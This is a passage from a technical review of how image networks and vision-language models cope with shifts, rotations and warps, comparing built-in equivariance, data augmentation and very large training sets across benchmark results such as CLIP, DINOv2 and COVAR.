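Dynamic routing, the most distinctive part of the design, appears to make little difference to accuracy or even lower it. Adding it to a capsule network that used the same matrices at every position lowered Gu and colleagues' affNIST score from 93.6% to 90.1%. A deeper capsule network in *RobCaps* (2023) scored 87.6% with routing and 87.7% without. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) trained capsule networks with four routing layers on affNIST itself and found that only about 7 of the 16 capsules in one layer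 were still active. Those networks reached 99.2% accuracy, which also shows that the distorted digits become easy to classify once they are in the training set.

### Built-in symmetry or augmentation

With enough data and computation, a network might learn from augmented pictures everything that built-in symmetry provides. *SEIS* shows that augmentation teaches some equivariance. Training with affine distortions raised a network's equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

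Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained equivariant and ordinary transformers of many sizes to predict how rigid objects interact. The equivariant transformers learned more from the same number of examples, but ordinary ones trained with augmentation caught up after enough passes through the data. Those extra passes required more computation, and when both kinds of model used the same amount of computation, the equivariant ones did better at every amount tested.

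Augmentation can therefore make up for scarce data if computation is plentiful, while built-in symmetry makes better use of a fixed amount of computation. This is strong evidence against the idea that built-in symmetry matters only for small models, but it comes from simulated physics, where the symmetry is exact, whereas photographs have a preferred upright direction and a pixel grid.

*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared the same network with built-in equivariance and with augmentation on QM9, a collection of small molecules. The equivariant version's error fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate with very little data. This last result, like Michaeli and Soudry's results on small collections of photographs, goes against the usual argument that built-in symmetry helps most when examples are scarce.

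For photographs, the evidence suggests, on balance, that the benefit is smaller at scale. *Contrastive Learning Via Equivariant Representation* (2024) describes CLeVER, a method that encourages a network to learn equivariance from distorted copies of images instead of fixing it in the filters. CLeVER made a small vision transformer more robust, but the gain was smaller on all of ImageNet than on a subset of 100 classes. The benefit grew as the distortions became more complex. These results are weaker evidence than Brehmer and colleagues' test because the symmetry is learned and the comparison does not cover a range of computing budgets.

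The choice also depends on the kind of distortion. Covering eight rotations and four sizes requires 32 copies of each filter, and Cohen and Welling warn that listing every transformation may be impossible when there are many. Elastic warps can't be reduced to a short list, but a program can easily apply them to training pictures. Built-in rotation is easiest to justify for microscope slides or satellite images, which have no natural upright direction, so a few rotations cover much of the variation.

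## Whether very large training sets replace built-in invariance

Image models now often train on hundreds of millions of photographs. A collection that large includes objects at many positions, angles and sizes, so a network might learn invariance from it without blurring, repeated filters or any other special design.

### The argument from scale

Gunasekar (2022) suggests in *Generalization to translation shifts* that, with extremely large training sets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors", where priors are the assumptions a designer builds into a network. Radford and colleagues, who developed the image model CLIP, argued more broadly that training on large, general data, combined with testing on a wide range of tasks, leads to more robust systems (quoted in Shifman and Weiss).

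Networks trained on ImageNet tolerate shifts mainly in pictures typical of the training set, because of photographer's bias, the tendency of people to frame subjects in similar ways. A larger and more varied training set should make more pictures typical. However, people also framed most of the photographs on the web, so larger sets can have the same bias. Ordinary training also rewards correct answers without requiring the network to give the same output for a picture x and its distorted version Tx, that is, f(Tx) = f(x).

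Gunasekar's own experiments used small datasets and tested a narrower question, whether varied training pictures can replace convolution. Gunasekar placed each 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture in the middle of a plain 48-pixel frame, trained five networks on the framed pictures, then moved the test pictures by up to 8 pixels in each direction. Without augmentation, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 90.9% of centred pictures correctly, but only 81.8% in the worst position. Networks without convolution, including a transformer, lost as much as 30% to 50%.

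Augmentation removed most of this difference. After training with mirrored copies and shifts of up to 4 pixels, a version of ResNet-18 scored between 95.6% and 96.0% at every position, including positions twice as far from the centre as any it had seen in training. With a stronger mix of augmentations, the transformer also became robust, and its accuracy on centred pictures reached 97.3%, close to the ResNet's.

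When Gunasekar removed the shifts and shears from the strong mixture, training on the rest still raised the transformer's accuracy on centred pictures from 77.6% to 95.1%, but hardly improved its tolerance to shifts. The model needed variety in position to learn to ignore position, so a larger training set helps with shifts only if it contains enough of that variety.

The test also leaves out the smallest shifts. Gunasekar enlarged the framed pictures from 48 to 224 pixels, so moving a picture by one pixel moved it by almost five in the network's input. The scores are also average accuracies, which can stay constant while individual predicted labels change. Azulay and Weiss shifted the input by a single pixel and also varied the picture's size, and they found that augmentation taught networks a much narrower tolerance.

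### One-pixel shifts in CLIP and DINOv2

CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions. It turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, called features, and training makes the lists similar when the two belong together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's features with those of each possible label and chooses the closest. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from pictures alone, so it needs a small extra classifier to produce labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports training sets of 400 million pairs for OpenAI's original CLIP and 142 million pictures for DINOv2. ImageNet, by comparison, has about 1.3 million training pictures.

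Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. They used the realistic shifts described earlier, moving the window over 1,000 photographs while keeping the object fully in view. According to their summary, a one-pixel shift can significantly change how such models represent about 40% of test pictures.

That figure is a strict measure. It counts a picture if any one-pixel shift changes its nearest match in the picture search described earlier, even if its label stays the same. Several pictures may be almost equally similar, so a small change in the features can change which one ranks first. For one photograph of a lens cap, DINOv2's nearest match was always one of four pictures across all 1,024 positions of the window. The labels were much more stable, as the table shows.

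| Unchanged after a one-pixel shift (%) | Label, random shift | Label, every shift | Nearest picture, random shift | Nearest picture, every shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 96.1 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |

DINOv2's label stayed the same after 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts, and for 93.5% of pictures it stayed the same after every one-pixel shift. One-pixel shifts are therefore a much smaller problem for someone who only needs a label than one would expect from the 40% figure. The nearest-picture figures matter more for image search and other programs that use the features directly.

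The first three networks in the table trained only on ImageNet, so comparing them helps separate the effects of size, data and design. ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Large share a design and a training set, but some shift could change the label of 10.2% of pictures for the smaller network and 5.7% for the larger. ResNet-50, an older design, did worse than both.

ConvNeXt-Large beat DINOv2 and OpenCLIP on all four measures, although DINOv2 had trained on about 110 times as many pictures and OpenCLIP on more than 1,500 times as many. This suggests that the amount of data isn't decisive, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that learned from ImageNet's labels, while DINOv2 is a transformer that learned without labels. A plain transformer trained on ImageNet is closer to DINOv2 in design, and it kept the same nearest picture under every shift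 for only 37.2% of pictures, compared with 62.4% for DINOv2. Large-scale training may explain part of that difference, but the two transformers also learned in different ways.

The clearest evidence that design helps comes from the alias-free ConvNeXt, which is the same size as ConvNeXt-Tiny and was also trained on ImageNet. Its label changed under some one-pixel shift for only 2.7% of pictures. However, its accuracy in Shifman and Weiss's test was 74.9%, and its worst-case accuracy can't be higher than that. DINOv2 had an accuracy of 84.1% and changed its label under some shift for 6.6% of pictures, so its worst-case accuracy is at least 77.5%, assuming both figures describe the same kind of pictures. DINOv2 is therefore still the better choice for a user who cares about correct answers.

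### Patches and position codes

DINOv2's remaining errors seem to come partly from its design. As the window slides across a photograph, the probability DINOv2 gives to the correct label rises and falls at regular intervals. Shifman and Weiss attribute this to the way the transformer divides the picture into a grid of patches, because the contents of every patch change unless the picture shifts by a whole patch. More training pictures don't remove the grid, so the network has to learn to compensate for it.

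DINOv2's features also carry information about where each patch lies in the picture. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, measured this on 100 microscope pictures of materials that look much the same throughout. They fitted a linear formula to predict a patch's position from its features, using about 2.5% of the patches, and tested it on the rest. It explained at least 80% of the variation in position. Some of the features increase from one side of the picture to the other, whatever the picture shows.

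DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, has the same bias even though its position codes describe only the relative positions of patches. CLIP and several networks trained with labels have much less. Since CLIP and DINOv2 were both trained on very large collections, the bias seems to depend more on what the network was trained to do than on how much data it had.

The position bias may not change a classifier's label, because the classifier can learn to ignore the features that encode position. But it caused errors when researchers used the features to separate materials in microscope pictures. Pawlowsky and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the original position codes and making each patch pay less attention to patches further away. They then trained the altered network to reproduce the original features. It kept most of its accuracy at marking out objects in photographs, and its features became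 more uniform across the microscope pictures.

### Warped and rotated pictures

Liu and colleagues tested nine kinds of image change, but only one, an elastic warp, is clearly a distortion. The others alter brightness, add noise or blur the picture. The warp lowered a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 63.5% and the largest DINOv2 model's from 86.6% to 85.0%. On food photographs the losses were almost equal, at 4.8 points for CLIP and 4.5 for DINOv2, so DINOv2's advantage on ImageNet does not hold on every dataset.

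ResNet-50 lost 31 points under the elastic warps in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test. Liu and colleagues chose their own range of distortion strengths, so the loss they measured is not directly comparable.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the warp moves a model's features, using the radius of the smallest ball containing the features of all warped copies of a picture. The radius was larger for the larger of two CLIP transformers but smaller for the larger of two DINOv2 models, so a larger model isn't always more stable. The warp moved the features of convolutional CLIP models further than those of similarly sized CLIP transformers trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. Built-in convolution therefore did not make CLIP more stable by this measure, although the radius doesn't measure how close the moved features came to another class.

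Rotation had a larger effect in COVAR, a test from *Concept Regions Matter* by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025). They took 50 ImageNet photographs of each of 33 kinds of object, used an image generator to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds, and rotated the new images by random angles of up to 45 degrees. A second generator filled the empty corners, so the networks saw no black borders. The researchers tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

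A large model scored 57.4% on the rotated pictures and a small one 30.1%, but the small model was also worse on the unrotated ones. The paper's text attributes these two scores to the wrong model versions, so the table below uses the scores from the paper's results table. The number after the slash in each model's name is the width of its patches in pixels, and the last column is the rotated score divided by the unrotated one.

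| Model | Training pairs | Unrotated (%) | Rotated (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 47.9 | 30.1 | 63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 52.2 | 42.6 | 82 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 56.5 | 49.2 | 87 |
| ViT-L/14 (DFN) | 2 billion | 59.1 | 51.3 | 87 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION) | 2 billion | 59.7 | 53.9 | 90 |
| ViT-H/14 | 5 billion | 63.2 | 57.4 | 91 |

The large model kept 91% of its accuracy and the small one 63%. Most of that gap appears between the first two rows, where the models differ only in patch width. Halving the width raised the share kept from 63% to 82%. The three ViT-L/14 models differ only in their training data, and training on five times as many pairs raised the share by three points or not at all. In this test, narrower patches helped with rotation far more than additional training data did.

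COVAR also includes shifts of up to a fifth of the picture's width and height, which hardly affected average accuracy. The large model scored 63.2% before the shifts and 63.3% after. As in Gunasekar's test, the labels a model gives individual pictures can change even when its average accuracy doesn't.

A new viewpoint or a smaller object reduced accuracy much more than rotation did. A change of viewpoint, which no displacement field can produce, lowered the large model's accuracy to 35.9%. When Agarwal and colleagues instead made the objects up to eight times smaller by adding scenery around them, accuracy fell to 38.2%. Part of this loss is unavoidable because a small object shows less detail. But the model also relied more on the background, which caused 29% of its errors, up from 16%. In one example, a CLIP model correctly identified an elephant on a railway track, but called it a freight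 car when the elephant was smaller. A very large training set may even encourage this kind of mistake, since photographs of railway tracks very often show trains.

All these scores come from pictures with artificial backgrounds, which lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by about 24 points before any distortion. Models might keep a different share of their accuracy under distortion if the photographs had their original backgrounds.

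### Models that answer questions

Many systems now combine an image network with a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether small distortions change the answers. They applied eight sideways cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels to each of 560 pictures. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. A single shift changed the answer for 8% and 7%, respectively. With rotations of 30 degrees in either direction, at least one answer changed for 15% and 16% of pictures, although some questions concern directions, so a different answer can be correct.

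Five much smaller open models changed their answers under some shift for between 11% and 24% of pictures from the full version of the same test. The two closed models fall in the middle of that range, so their greater size and training did not make them visibly more stable under shifts. Both models are old, and these figures do not cover their successors.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested newer models on a different task, which was to decide whether rotating the first picture in a pair could produce the second. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%.

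| Correct decisions (%) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5 | 92.7 | 77.7 |
| Cartoons | 98.2 | 90.3 | 70.1 |
| Sketches | 92.3 | 86.5 | 57.3 |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 75.6 | 76.9 | 54.2 |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.8 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| Printed English letters | 74.3 | 89.3 | 52.7 |

All three models did best on photographs, somewhat worse on sketches, and much worse on most of the written characters. A model that could handle rotation in general would do about equally well on all of them, because the geometry is the same. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models take a shortcut. If both photographs show a dog, a model can classify them as a match without comparing their shapes, but this doesn't work for a character it cannot name.

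The table is better evidence for a difference between photographs and characters than for the role of familiarity. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worse on handwritten English letters than on characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. The test used quarter and half turns for the pictures but angles from 10 to 90 degrees for the characters, so the angles may explain part of the drop.

Familiarity mattered in a second test, where the models had to match a character with a smaller copy. Every model correctly matched more than 98% of printed English letters, but only 74% to 83% of characters from the 50 scripts.

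Some of the failures also reflect how the models understood the question. They answered "no" far too often, and one small model rejected almost every pair. After Qiu and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 one matching and one non-matching pair as examples, it recognised 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, and still correctly rejected 91% of non-matching pairs, down from 94%. GPT-5.2 must already have had some of the necessary visual information to improve this much after two examples.

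### Naming an object and noticing that it has turned

A model can classify a rotated object correctly without detecting the rotation, because classification needs invariance and detection needs features that change with the angle. A perfectly invariant network would classify every rotated dog correctly but could not distinguish an upright dog from a rotated one.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models could name an object and recognise that it had been rotated, using the same pictures for both. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the object in every pair of photographs but recognised only 19% of the rotated pairs as rotations. Across all six models and all four kinds of picture, naming accuracy was at least 94.5%. This was an easy test of invariance because the model had only seven names to pick from and was shown the upright picture next to the rotated one. COVAR is a harder test of naming because each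 model was shown only the rotated picture and had to pick from 1,000 labels.

Models also detect a rotation more easily than they estimate its angle. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting whether an object had turned. When they had to estimate the angle roughly, they scored 39.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Closed models did better overall but showed the same pattern.

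*Readable Yet Unpredictable* tested whether nine open models could predict how a short string would look upside down. Six of them read at least 93% of the strings correctly both before and after rotation, but the best of the nine predicted the rotated string only 6% of the time. The high reading scores are weak evidence of invariance, because the test used only characters that turn into other readable characters, as a 6 turns into a 9. The models also struggled when given the string as text instead of an image, so at least part of the difficulty is not visual.

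Stronger models still lose accuracy when a task requires them to reason about rotated views. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) has models combine several views of a scene. With three views, a rotation of 23 degrees lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.83 to 0.64 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.75 to 0.58. The best Gemini model scored 0.67 at 23 degrees and 0.61 at 45 degrees, but 0.78 at 90 degrees, so slanted views seem harder than a quarter turn. The task requires models to work out how the views fit together, so the scores don't measure how often a model would misname a rotated object.
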